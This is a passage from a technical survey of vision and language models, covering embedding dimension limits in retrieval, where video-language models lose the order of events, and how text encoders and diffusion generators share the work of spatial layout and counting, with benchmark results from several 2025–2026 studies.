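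Models with longer embeddings did better. But for 46 documents and a gap of 0.2, the formula requires only three dimensions, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues also solved the small version in 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, without an encoder to produce them from text. The models therefore had enough dimensions, and the difficulty must lie in getting an encoder to use them. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) examines this difference between what the geometry allows and what trained encoders achieve, on LIMIT and other collections.

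Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, replied with an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed. If a threshold only has to separate relevant from irrelevant documents, however narrowly, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, or five when k = 2. Such narrow margins would not survive rounding or small changes in the input. The best possible margin shrinks roughly as 1/(2√k), and a number of dimensions proportional to k log n, where n is the number of documents, is enough to come close to it. For a given k, multiplying the number of documents by a thousand therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions.

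The training loss matters more than the lower bound suggests. Weller and colleagues adjusted their vectors with InfoNCE, the type of loss that CLIP uses, and found that more documents kept requiring more dimensions. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with SigLIP's sigmoid loss, which judges each pair separately, about five dimensions were enough almost regardless of the number of documents. Both experiments adjusted the vectors directly, so they are weak evidence about encoders that have to learn from captions. On CLEVR-bind, Kang and colleagues measured 13.3% for SigLIP and 20.2% for CLIP.

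## Finding the stage at which temporal order is lost

People can instruct a machine with a video instead of a sentence. Someone might film themselves opening a cupboard and then pouring a drink, and have a robot copy them. Or a robot might record its own attempt and have a video-language model (a language model that also takes in video) judge whether it did what its user wanted. In both cases the order of events is part of the instruction. Text encoders often fail to distinguish clearly between "before" and "after", and video models can also lose the order of events.

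### Two clips with the same frames

Suppose a clip shows a hand opening a cupboard, followed by a close-up of juice pouring into a glass. Swapping the two halves turns "open, then pour" into "pour, then open" without changing any frame. A model that treats a video as an unordered collection of frames gives both clips the same embedding, so the ceiling of ½ applies. Most real footage is easier because a single frame can reveal the order. For example, if the cupboard stays in view during the pouring, its door is open in one clip and shut in the other.

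Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, state exactly when a question requires order. Let M(V) be the frames of clip V with their order discarded, q the question and y the correct answer. Telling answer c from answer c′ requires order if, for every question,

P(M(V) | q, y = c) = P(M(V) | q, y = c′).

The unordered frames then carry no information about which of the two answers is correct.

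A rolling ball shows how to meet this condition. The table gives its position at five equally spaced moments.

| | Speeding up | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling right | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 |
| Rolling left | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 |

The clips on each diagonal contain the same positions in opposite orders. If all four clips are equally common, you cannot tell from the unordered positions whether the ball is speeding up. But you can tell from the spacing of the positions if the test includes only balls that roll right.

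### Removing, shuffling and reversing frames

An auditor can learn a good deal without looking inside the model, by changing the video and keeping the question fixed.

| Change to the video | What the change in accuracy measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blank frames | How much the model needs the video at all | The model may fail only because blank input is unusual |
| One frame repeated | How much it gains from having several frames | The first frame may reveal which event came first |
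| Shuffled frames | How much it gains from seeing frames in order | Open doors and full glasses may still reveal the order |
| Reversed frames | Whether its answers depend on direction | A wrong answer may be a correct account of the reversed clip |

Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, applied these changes to Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, two families of open video-language models. On TempCompass, a set of questions about short videos, both families scored just over 20 points higher with the full video than with one frame. Showing the frames in order instead of shuffled raised scores by 17 points for Molmo2 and 15 for Qwen3-VL. These gains varied widely by type of question. On questions about how an object changes, order added 37 points for both families. On questions about speed, the extra frames added 11 points, but their order added only 5 for Molmo2 and 1 for Qwen3-VL.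 On questions about which action a clip shows, accuracy was about 50% even with blank frames, compared with 29% for guessing.

A small drop in accuracy when frames are shuffled is ambiguous. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, point out that shuffled frames still show objects and their states, so the model may ignore order or may not need it. Questions that meet Luan and colleagues' condition remove this ambiguity, because shuffling should reduce accuracy on them to chance.

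Reversed clips need two answer keys, one for the original events and one for the reversed events. Luan and colleagues tested the model Qwen3.5-9B on the TOMATO benchmark before and after extra training on motion. Scored with the original key, both versions did about equally badly on reversed clips (22.3% and 24.5%). But on the 457 questions where reversal turns the correct answer into another known answer, such as "accelerating" into "decelerating", the model gave the reversed answer 19.9% of the time before the extra training and 54.5% after. The trained model correctly described the reversed clips much more often, but the original key counted those answers as mistakes.

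### Following two signals through one model

If a model fails these tests, the next step is to find where the order is lost. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In this model, a vision encoder turns the video into vectors for small patches of the picture. A projector merges neighbouring patches and converts them into tokens, which the language model processes together with the question.

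The researchers trained linear probes on two tasks at six points along this route. One task was to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards, using 1,300 clips and their reversed copies. The other was to identify the camera movement (zooming in or out, panning left or right) in 1,600 synthetic clips. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Stage | Forwards or backwards (guessing: 50) | Camera movement (guessing: 25) |
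|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1 | 39.3 |
| Projector | 71.3 | 37.8 |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2 | 36.1 |
| Layer 9 | 67.9 | 37.4 |
| Layer 18 | 51.4 | 32.8 |
| Layer 26 | 53.0 | 34.2 |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the two failures occur at different stages. The encoder passes on the direction of playback, but the language model overrides it based on how events normally unfold. The encoder never captures camera movement. A change to the language model could therefore restore direction, but restoring camera movement would require a different encoder.

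The models' answers fit this account. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B could tell if clips were playing forwards or backwards. The model gave the same answer for every clip and scored 50.0% and 51.6% on two sets. Sethuraman and colleagues asked eight models to identify one of six camera movements, and the models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. Guessing would score 16.7%, and people scored 98%.

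The same model can thus fail to use one signal it has while barely receiving another, and a single score for "temporal understanding" would hide the difference. The camera signal is weak but present. With 320 test clips, a guessing probe would usually score within five points of 25%, and all six results are above that range. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100, the score for camera movement falls from 19 at the encoder to 12 at layer 26, while the score for direction falls from 46 to 6. By this measure, the late layers retain slightly more about the camera than about direction.

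The probe may also have hidden some of the camera signal, because the researchers averaged the encoder's vectors for all the patches at each time step before training the probe on them. Some of the clips simulate a pan by sliding the picture sideways and wrapping it round at the edge. Every frame in those clips has nearly the same content in different places, so averaging over the whole picture removes much of the difference between frames. An auditor could average the left, middle and right of the picture separately and see whether the probe's accuracy rises.

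### Can a later stage recover what the encoder did not compute?

The same study has stronger evidence that this encoder does not combine information from different moments. It starts by merging frames in pairs. If w₁ and w₂ are the filters that it applies to frames x₁ and x₂, the result is

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)·(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)·(x₁ − x₂).

Swapping the frames changes only the sign of the last term. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two filters have a cosine similarity of 0.996, and the difference between them accounts for less than 1% of their energy. The encoder therefore almost averages the two frames, which nearly erases their order within the pair. In the researchers' test images, none of the encoder's 32 later layers passed information from one pair to another.

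To see how much this matters, they cut pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or together in a grid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 4% of questions correctly when the quarters appeared one after another and 48% when they appeared together, while people scored 84% and 96%. Both formats showed the same quarters, so the difficulty lay in combining them over time.

However, an encoder that never compares frames may still pass on everything needed for the comparison. The language model receives tokens from all the pairs and can compare them itself, if it learns to. Luan and colleagues provide a test case in Molmo2-8B, which encodes every frame separately. They froze the encoder and projector and trained only small additions to the language model. Before training, a linear probe on the frozen features distinguished accelerating from decelerating objects with 53% accuracy,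 about the same as guessing. After training, the model itself reached 90%. The frozen features must have contained the information in a form that the probe could not read.

Near-chance probe results at the encoder don't prove that the problem can't be fixed at a later stage. If the information is spread across separate frames, training the language model to compare them may be enough. But if the frames are too far apart in time to show the event, or if merging has erased it, the input or the encoder has to change.

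Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model in Luan and colleagues' study, had a different problem. A probe on the video tokens in its middle layers identified acceleration with 84% accuracy. The probe's accuracy fell to 60% by the last layer at the position where the model produces its answer, and the model's own choice was right 52% of the time. The same training raised the probe's accuracy at that point to 85% and the model's to 90%, but barely changed the video tokens. The original model had evidently computed the motion without making it available for the answer. These probes used 164 clips, so each figure is uncertain by about seven points.

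### Comparing probes that receive different inputs

The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B come from two kinds of probe. At the encoder and projector, the probe receives one vector per time step, concatenated in the correct order. Inside the language model, it receives only the vector of the last video token. The drop from 71.3% at the projector to 66.2% at layer 3 may therefore come from the change of input, as Sethuraman and colleagues warn.

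The arrangement also explains how an encoder that hardly compares frames can score 73.1% on direction. Suppose each frame's vector includes a number for how full a glass is. A probe with a negative weight on the first time step and a positive weight on the last can tell filling from emptying, although no single vector contains the direction. The probe can compare the frames only because the researchers supplied the time steps in order.

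The fall from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18 is better evidence, because the probes at both layers have the same design and the same kind of input. But it does not prove that expectations overrode the signal. The information may have moved to other tokens, passed to the answer position in an earlier layer, or taken a form that a linear probe cannot read. Even a successful probe does not show what information the model uses. When Luan and colleagues removed up to 16 of the directions from which a probe could read acceleration, the trained models' choices changed by at most 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 for random directions.

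Rahman's result for Qwen3-VL-4B looks like the opposite pattern but is compatible with this one. A probe that had to identify each frame's place in the sequence from the average of that frame's tokens was 27% accurate at the input to layer 3 and 84% accurate by layer 20. A model can encode that a frame is the seventh without encoding whether the glass is filling or emptying.

To compare stages fairly, an auditor should use the same tokens, averaging and type of probe at each stage, and add a probe at the answer position. Where the architecture makes this impossible, the auditor should put the results from before and after the change of input in separate tables.

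### When frames and position indices disagree

A model's answer about the direction of events can come from three sources. The first is semantic expectation, based on the fact that candles, for example, usually melt rather than re-form. The second is the visual sequence, which is the order of the frames. The third is the position index, a number attached to each token that the attention layers use to place it in order.

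In an ordinary video, the frames and indices always agree. Rahman's conflict test makes them disagree by playing the frames in reverse while keeping each frame's original index. If a background changes from pink to blue in the original clip, the frames now run from blue to pink, but the indices still indicate pink to blue. The table gives results for questions about the direction of a moving object, as percentages of answers, where guessing would give 25%.

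| Model | Reversed clip, indices agree: reversed answer | Conflict: reversed answer | Conflict: original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63 | 61 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79 | 65 | 5 |
| Molmo2 4B | 65 | 5 | 62 |
| Molmo2 8B | 60 | 8 | 67 |

Both families usually describe a reversed clip correctly when the indices agree with the frames. When the two conflict, Qwen3-VL follows the frames and Molmo2 follows the indices. A third family, PerceptionLM, falls between them. On questions about changing objects, its original answers outnumbered its reversed ones by about 50 percentage points, compared with 82 to 96 for Molmo2 and 14 to 23 for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's figures are above zero partly because a model can answer many of these questions from a single frame. When Rahman kept only questions that required motion, Qwen3-VL no longer gave more original answers than reversed ones.

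Molmo2's result follows almost entirely from its design. Its video tokens can all attend to one another, so their arrival order makes almost no difference, and only the indices distinguish early frames from late ones. Reversing the frames while each keeps its index gives Molmo2 nearly the same input as the original clip, apart from the written timestamps, so its answer does not mean that it ignores the pictures. In Qwen3-VL, each token can attend only to earlier ones, so arrival order affects the computation directly. PerceptionLM has the same restriction but relies more on indices than Qwen3-VL does, so the type of attention cannot be the whole explanation.

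A shuffling experiment supports this reading. Shuffling the frames lowered the 4B Molmo2's accuracy from 72.8% to 54.5%, and giving each frame its original index restored it to 72.7%. For the 4B Qwen3-VL, shuffling lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 56.8%, and the same correction raised it only to 61.2%.

The difference matters in practice because the software that assigns the indices can have bugs. When Rahman showed the models ordinary clips with reversed indices, accuracy on questions about changing objects fell from 96.5% to 31.2% for the 4B Molmo2, but only from 94.4% to 86.8% for the 4B Qwen3-VL. The two models have similar scores on the benchmark as a whole, so those scores don't reflect this difference.

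Semantic expectation affected both families. Rahman also tested seven models on 95 reversed clips with matching indices. The models scored 19 to 33 points lower on these than on the originals. For six of the seven, 59% to 75% of the errors matched the correct answer for the forward clip, compared with about 37% if the errors were random. For example, models shown a construction film in reverse reported that the building was going up.

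This bias could distort a model's description of a demonstration, because the model may report the usual steps instead of the ones shown. Sethuraman and colleagues cut an action out of each of 100 clips and asked for a description of only what was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2025, did this without adding anything in 38% of cases, and people did so in 78%. A robot that works from such a description may put back a step that the demonstrator left out on purpose.

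Judging a recording carries a further risk because the request may include a claim about what happened. When a self-described expert gave the events in the wrong order, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the claim 81.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 96.2% for people. The test had no matching set of true claims, so a model that agrees with everything would look the same as one that defers to experts. An auditor of a video judge should pair every clip with a true claim and a false one.

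### What training teaches about time

Rewarding correct answers, an obvious remedy, does not encourage a model to use temporal order unless the answers depend on it. Sadhu and Cooper studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model produces several answers to a question and a program rewards the correct ones. They trained four open models, most of them on several mixes of data, and tested them on 105 questions about synthetic videos of colliding objects.

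Training Qwen3-VL-8B on questions of this kind raised its accuracy from 37.1% to 41.9% with the frames in order, and from 40.0% to 42.9% with the frames shuffled. With no frames, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 27.6%, more than twice the gain with ordered frames. Since guessing would give 25%, the model may have learned only to answer in the expected format. On questions about real videos, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.0%, although mixing real videos into the training avoided most of this loss.

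Across all the models and test sets, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the benefit of ordered over shuffled frames included zero. The intervals were typically ten points wide, so these results do not rule out a benefit. One 4B model clearly benefited from order. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of training steps, ordinary training on correct answers reached 71.3% and reinforcement learning reached 67.4%, with no clear difference in how much the models benefited from order.

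ArrowRL, the method that Xue and colleagues developed, rewards sensitivity to direction explicitly. For each clip, the model writes a group of eight responses. It also writes one response, õ, to the same clip in reverse. If o\* is the correct response, the reward for response o is

r = sim(o, o\*) + α [1 − sim(o, õ)],

where sim is a similarity score from 0 to 1 and α is 0.5. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards describing the clip differently from its reversed version. If a hand places cheese on a board, the reversed clip shows a hand picking it up. "Placing cheese" therefore earns more than "arranging cheese", which could describe either clip. For scenes that look the same in both directions, a difference would be spurious, so the method sets α to zero whenever õ is already close to the correct response.

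Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 56.2% on the researchers' own tests of temporal direction before training, 55.6% after training without the second term, and 60.7% after training with it. Ordinary training on the same data reached 57.4%.

But the gains varied widely between models. On the two sets of forward and reversed clips, ArrowRL raised Qwen2-VL-7B from 50.0% to 69.1% and from 51.6% to 72.6%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose only to 51.4% and 54.8%, even though a linear probe on its encoder had reached 73.1% on other clips. Yet it improved more than Qwen2-VL-7B on Vinoground, a test like Winoground but with videos, where its group score rose from 16.4%, about the level of guessing, to 27.2%. Learning to use order in descriptions evidently does not guarantee that a model can identify which way a clip is playing.

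Luan and colleagues changed the training data instead of the reward. They generated 4,000 synthetic clips, most of them with labels that meet their condition, and trained models on the correct answers. Qwen3.5-9B gained 21.7 points on TOMATO, compared with 4.3 when they shuffled the frames of the same clips during training and 1.3 when the training questions about those clips did not depend on order. The gains carried over to TimeBlind, a test that uses pairs of nearly identical videos and played no part in the design of the clips. The share of pairs with every question answered correctly rose from 25.0% to 42.7%, where guessing would give 6.25%. But accuracy on MotionBench, another set of motion questions, fell by 2.3 points.

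## Dividing the blame between text encoder and image generator

An image generator that draws a cup on the wrong side of a plate may have received an embedding in which the side was missing or unclear, or it may have misused one that made the side clear. The picture looks the same either way, so researchers separate the two causes by holding one component fixed and changing the other.

### How a diffusion model takes in text

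A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps. At every step, the network receives the current noisy picture and the text embedding. It divides the picture into patches, and each patch takes in the text through cross-attention. Let qᵢ be a vector that the network computes for patch i, and let kⱼ and vⱼ be two vectors, each of length d, that it computes for token j. The patch receives

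Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d).

The generator combines token vectors by summing them, and a sum is the same in any order. If each word had the same vector wherever it occurred, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" would produce the same sum. Word order matters only if the encoder includes each token's position or context in its vector.

Older generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL use a U-Net, a convolutional network with cross-attention added, while newer ones mostly use a diffusion transformer. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, image patches and text tokens attend to one another, so the generator also updates the token vectors and can combine words itself.

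The encoders have changed too. Early generators used CLIP's text encoder, which has about 124 million parameters. Imagen used T5, a much larger model trained on text alone. Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders, and FLUX.1 combines T5's token vectors with one pooled CLIP vector. The FLUX.2 models use general language models, Mistral or Qwen. Where a generator has several encoders, they may not contribute equally. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes classifiers built to predict, from token vectors inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whether the picture would leave out a named object. Their accuracy peaked in the middle steps for T5's tokens but stayed low throughout for CLIP's.

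### Removing the context from each word

A substitution test keeps the generator fixed and replaces the embedding with one that lacks some chosen information. If the pictures are as good as before, the generator did not need that information. If they get worse, the cause is less clear, because the generator may have used the information, or it may have mishandled the new embedding because it was too unlike the embeddings it was trained on.

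Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, ran this test on three diffusion transformers: Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein. They replaced each word's vector with an average over unrelated sentences. If e(s)ₚ is the encoder's vector at position p of sentence s, the new vector for word w at position p is

ê(w, p) = (1/|S|) Σ e(s)ₚ,

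where the sum runs over a set S of unrelated sentences, normally ten or more, that have w at position p. In "a white box on a black box", the vector for the first "box" comes from sentences that have "box" in the same place but are about other things. It cannot encode that this box is white, so the generator has to work that out from the order of the words.

They also built two poorer versions, one that ignores position and one that averages each token separately. The second therefore cannot tell "housework" from "workhouse", which both split into "house" and "work". To check that position survives averaging, they compared 230,000 token vectors with the averages for the same token at each position. For all three encoders tested, the closest average was usually the one for the correct position.

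Gemma-3, a vision-language model, compared pictures made from the full and reduced embeddings and judged whether either matched the prompt significantly better, and if so, which one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reduced embedding's picture was no worse than the full embedding's. The last column gives the reference rate, the percentage in which the full embedding's picture was no worse than the one made from words and positions.

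| Generator and prompts | Tokens | Words | Words and positions | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, DrawBench | 42.3 | 59.2 | 62.8 | 72.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, GenEval | 43.9 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, COCO | 46.4 | 49.9 | 70.5 | 77.7 |
| FLUX.1, DrawBench | 39.2 | 41.4 | 55.9 | 79.0 |
| FLUX.1, GenEval | 52.9 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 81.6 |
| FLUX.1, COCO | 55.1 | 57.0 | 64.9 | 82.2 |
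| FLUX.2, DrawBench | 31.0 | 40.8 | 54.0 | 85.2 |
| FLUX.2, GenEval | 33.5 | 44.0 | 66.9 | 96.9 |
| FLUX.2, COCO | 43.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 91.1 |

The rate with words and positions is at least about 65% in six of the nine rows, and the reference is mostly between 70% and 90%. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that these generators often use little from the encoder beyond the meaning and order of the words, and do the rest of the language processing themselves.

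The last two columns would match if the two embeddings worked equally well, but they differ by 5 to 10 points for Stable Diffusion 3, 8 to 23 for FLUX.1 and 25 to 31 for FLUX.2. On GenEval, Gemma-3 chose FLUX.2's picture from the full embedding in 33.1% of comparisons and the picture from the other embedding in 3.1%. The conclusion therefore fits Stable Diffusion 3 best and FLUX.2 worst. FLUX.2 is the only one of the three that uses a language model as its encoder.

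A small study with 25 people gave similar results. On 30 DrawBench prompts, participants saw no significant advantage for either embedding in 63% of cases, preferred the full embedding in 20% and preferred the reduced one in 16%. On 30 GenEval prompts, the figures were 60%, 25% and 14%.

### When both pictures are wrong

Gemma-3 was instructed to report no difference when "both are poor", so "no worse" includes cases where both pictures are wrong. If the full embedding produces a correct picture with probability a, and the judge considers only correctness, a substitute that always failed would still be rated no worse in a fraction 1 − a of comparisons. Stable Diffusion 3 gets 27.8% of GenEval's position prompts right, so on those prompts a useless embedding would be rated no worse about 72% of the time.

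GenEval's own scoring avoids this problem. It runs an object detector on each picture and checks the result against the prompt, so it marks a wrong picture as wrong even if the other picture is also wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures, first with the full embedding and then with words and positions only.

| Skill | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98.0 → 99.0 | 99.5 → 98.7 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
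| Two objects | 82.6 → 77.5 | 90.4 → 88.8 | 92.7 → 58.9 |
| Counting | 54.5 → 53.2 | 67.9 → 66.2 | 83.5 → 80.5 |
| Colours | 81.2 → 80.4 | 78.3 → 79.2 | 88.7 → 83.6 |
| Position | 27.8 → 23.8 | 31.6 → 36.3 | 62.4 → 55.8 |
| Attribute binding | 52.0 → 49.8 | 54.8 → 55.1 | 66.8 → 49.5 |
| Overall | 66.0 → 63.9 | 70.4 → 70.7 | 82.3 → 71.3 |

For Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the evidence supports the claim well. Attribute binding, the skill most likely to need context, barely changed. The position scores are less informative because a generator that placed the objects at random in one of the four possible directions might score about as well.

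FLUX.2 lost 11 points overall. Its largest loss was on prompts that only name two objects and so need hardly any grammar. It lost only 6.6 points on position prompts, which also require two objects. Missing context does not easily explain this pattern, and FLUX.2 may be mishandling an unfamiliar kind of embedding. The test therefore doesn't show whether FLUX.2 uses context or can do without it.

All three generators had trouble with two kinds of prompt. When the prompt asked for written words in the picture, the reduced embedding did at least as well as the full one in only 27% of cases for Stable Diffusion 3, 37% for FLUX.1 and 24% for FLUX.2. Quotation marks change the vector of the word inside them, and averaging over ordinary sentences removes the sign that "cat" is a word to write rather than an animal to draw. On 1,065 long, detailed prompts, the rates were 47.2%, 57.0% and 41.5%. Without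 position information, they fell to between 14% and 19%.

### Why older generators collapsed

With the same word-and-position embeddings, two U-Net generators produced pictures that had almost nothing to do with the prompts. On DrawBench, only 0.2% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures and 4% of SDXL's were no worse than those made with the usual embeddings. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets depend heavily on the encoder to interpret the prompt, whereas transformers can interpret it themselves.

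Unfamiliar input would explain such a complete collapse better than lost context would. A generator that loses context should still be able to draw a single named object, but these pictures looked much alike whatever the prompt. Both U-Nets also rely on CLIP alone, so the newer generators they are compared with differ in encoder as well as architecture.

A second experiment removed that difference. Spingarn and colleagues trained a U-Net and a transformer, each with 30 million parameters, on the same frozen T5 embeddings. The training pictures showed two coloured shapes, with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". With the reduced embedding, 67.56% of the transformer's pictures and 26.27% of the U-Net's were no worse.

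The architecture evidently matters, but the transformer's 67.56% is less impressive than it looks because the captions used only "left of" and "right of". A generator that drew both objects correctly and chose their sides at random would score about 50%, so the transformer could have lost much of the spatial information. The U-Net scored well below 50%, so it must have lost more than left-right information.

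### Two ways to place an object

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch to draw a red shape and a blue shape in one of eight spatial relations. They used several text encoders, including one that gives each token a fixed random vector plus a code for its position. These vectors carry no meaning or context, so the generator receives only the identity and order of the tokens, much as in the word-and-position test.

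The table gives the percentage of pictures with the correct objects in the correct relation. The captions in training followed the first pattern.

| Text encoder | "square is above circle" | "square above circle" | "square is above the circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with positions | 84.3 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| Random vectors without positions | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| T5 | 80.8 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
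| CLIP | 75.9 | 76.2 | 78.2 |

The second row shows how a collision limits accuracy. Without positions, "red square above blue circle" has the same embedding as three other prompts: "blue circle above red square", "blue square above red circle" and "red circle above blue square". No picture fits more than one of the four, so accuracy can be at most ¼, and the model came close to that.

For positions, the generator learned its own way to interpret the relation, using two attention heads (each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads). From the first denoising step, a head in layer 2 matches the relation word to places in the picture. For "above", its response is strongest at the top and fades towards the bottom, which tags the patches where the first object belongs. A few steps later, a head in layer 4 uses the tag to connect those patches to the word for the shape.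 When Wang and colleagues blocked the first head's access to the relation word, spatial accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. Blocking the second head's access to the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads in the same way had little effect.

The generator trained with T5 works differently, because T5 has already mixed information about the whole sentence into each word's vector. Masking the relation word made little difference, but masking the second shape word lowered spatial accuracy by 50%. To test whether that shape word's vector carries the relation, the researchers estimated what each part of the sentence contributes to it. In "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the "lower left" part from the vector for "square" and added three times the "lower right" part. The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and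 colours.

Wang and colleagues argue that this shortcut makes the T5 model fragile. The training captions never put "the" before a shape. Adding it shifts the second shape's vector in directions that the generator interprets as spatial relations, and spatial accuracy falls to 49.8% even though the shapes and colours stay correct. But the shortcut alone cannot explain the fragility, because their CLIP model also takes the relation from the second shape word and adding "the" does not harm it.

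They also examined PixArt-Sigma, an existing generator trained on real pictures. It handled spatial relations so badly that only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. For its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns.

### Concepts that fade in the last text layers

A further result suggests that the encoder's last layers can make some words harder to use. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, studied prompts that contradict something with a single familiar appearance, such as a purple Earth or a knitted Mona Lisa. Generators often ignore the unusual word. The researchers added an earlier layer's output, c_h, to the final embedding, c_f:

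c = c_f + λc_h,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. They took c_h from the encoder's first transformer block, used the sum only in the early denoising steps, which fix the layout, and then went back to c_f.

They measured success with a question-answering model's estimate of the probability that the picture shows what the prompt describes. For landmarks made of unusual materials, this score rose from 0.525 to 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 3, the largest gain they found. The score for the same category did not improve with Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.516 to 0.514). Gains on two sets of more ordinary prompts were tiny (0.866 to 0.871 and 0.744 to 0.748).

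Won and colleagues explain the gains with the data processing inequality, by which a later layer cannot contain more information about the prompt than an earlier one. But the two layers contain the same amount if every prompt has a different final embedding, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved is normal for decoder-only language models. The gains may instead arise because the last layers leave "purple" in a form that the generator cannot use well, or because adding c_h gives the unusual word more weight, even if the final embedding was adequate. A probe trained to recover the colour from c_f would help to tell these explanations apart.

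The researchers also tried c_h alone in the early steps. In c_h, each word's vector has passed through one transformer block, so it has absorbed context only once. This version still scored higher than the normal embedding in most categories of their benchmark, with both generators. That supports the view that generators need little context from the encoder, at least for deciding the layout. It also suggests that Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net, collapsed in the word-and-position test partly because the averages were unfamiliar. The evidence is indirect, because the later steps used the normal embedding.

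### What would reconcile these results

The random-vector model learned to place objects from tokens and their order alone, which supports the claim by Spingarn and colleagues that a transformer can do this. The T5 model shows that a generator may not learn to do it if the encoder has already combined the words. Which method a large generator learns may depend on its captions. If every caption has the same pattern, the second noun's vector is a reliable guide to the layout. In varied captions, that vector also changes for many irrelevant reasons, so the relation word is a more reliable guide. PixArt-Sigma fits this explanation, but only on one prompt.

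Retraining the small T5 model on captions with articles, synonyms and different word orders would be one test of this explanation. If the explanation is right, the retrained model should tolerate an added "the", and removing context should no longer reduce its spatial accuracy much.

A second test would give a large generator conflicting cues about position. The auditor encodes "a cup to the left of a plate" but replaces the vector for "plate" with the one from "a cup to the right of a plate". If the generator then draws the cup on the right, it relies on context that the encoder put into the noun, and if it draws the cup on the left, it relies on the relation word. Every vector comes from a real sentence and keeps its usual position, so unfamiliar input is less of a concern than with averages. The test should include only prompts that the generator gets right in both directions with the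 normal embedding.

If context turns out not to matter, the generator needs improving, since a larger text encoder is unlikely to improve the layout. The component at fault can also vary by skill. For large numbers, the earlier probe by Yue and Vance already points to the generator, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stopped following number words soon after ten, although its CLIP vector still ranked them well.

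### Counting and layout in late 2026

Generators have improved a great deal on simple prompts. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports GenEval position scores of 0.22 for FLUX.1 Dev, 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 0.76 for Qwen-Image, and 0.85 for the paper's own model. On counting, Qwen-Image scored 0.89 and the paper's model 0.78. Recent models score around 0.90 overall.

GenEval can hardly measure further progress, partly because its detector makes mistakes. In an audit in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined pictures that the detector had marked wrong and judged 35 of 41 correct on counting and 29 of 41 on colours. *SANEval* (Ramachandran and Yin, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.030 for GenEval in its validation sample and only 0.222 for its own scorer. The detector's errors probably affect full and reduced embeddings about equally, so the earlier comparison between them is more reliable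 than the absolute scores.

A high score may also be partly due to another component. In *Lens* (2026), a language model rewrites each GenEval prompt before the generator receives it. Its instructions describe how GenEval scores pictures and require it to follow the benchmark's list of objects, counts and positions over the prompt where the two differ. An auditor should therefore record the text that reaches the encoder.

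On much harder prompts, even the leading generators usually fail. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Its strict score is the percentage of scored pictures that meet every requirement.

| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | All nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
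| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 | 9.9 | 15.1 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

Hu and colleagues chose these prompts because they are difficult, and the spatial ones cover perspective and unfolded solids as well as simple layout. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a generator would misplace one cup.

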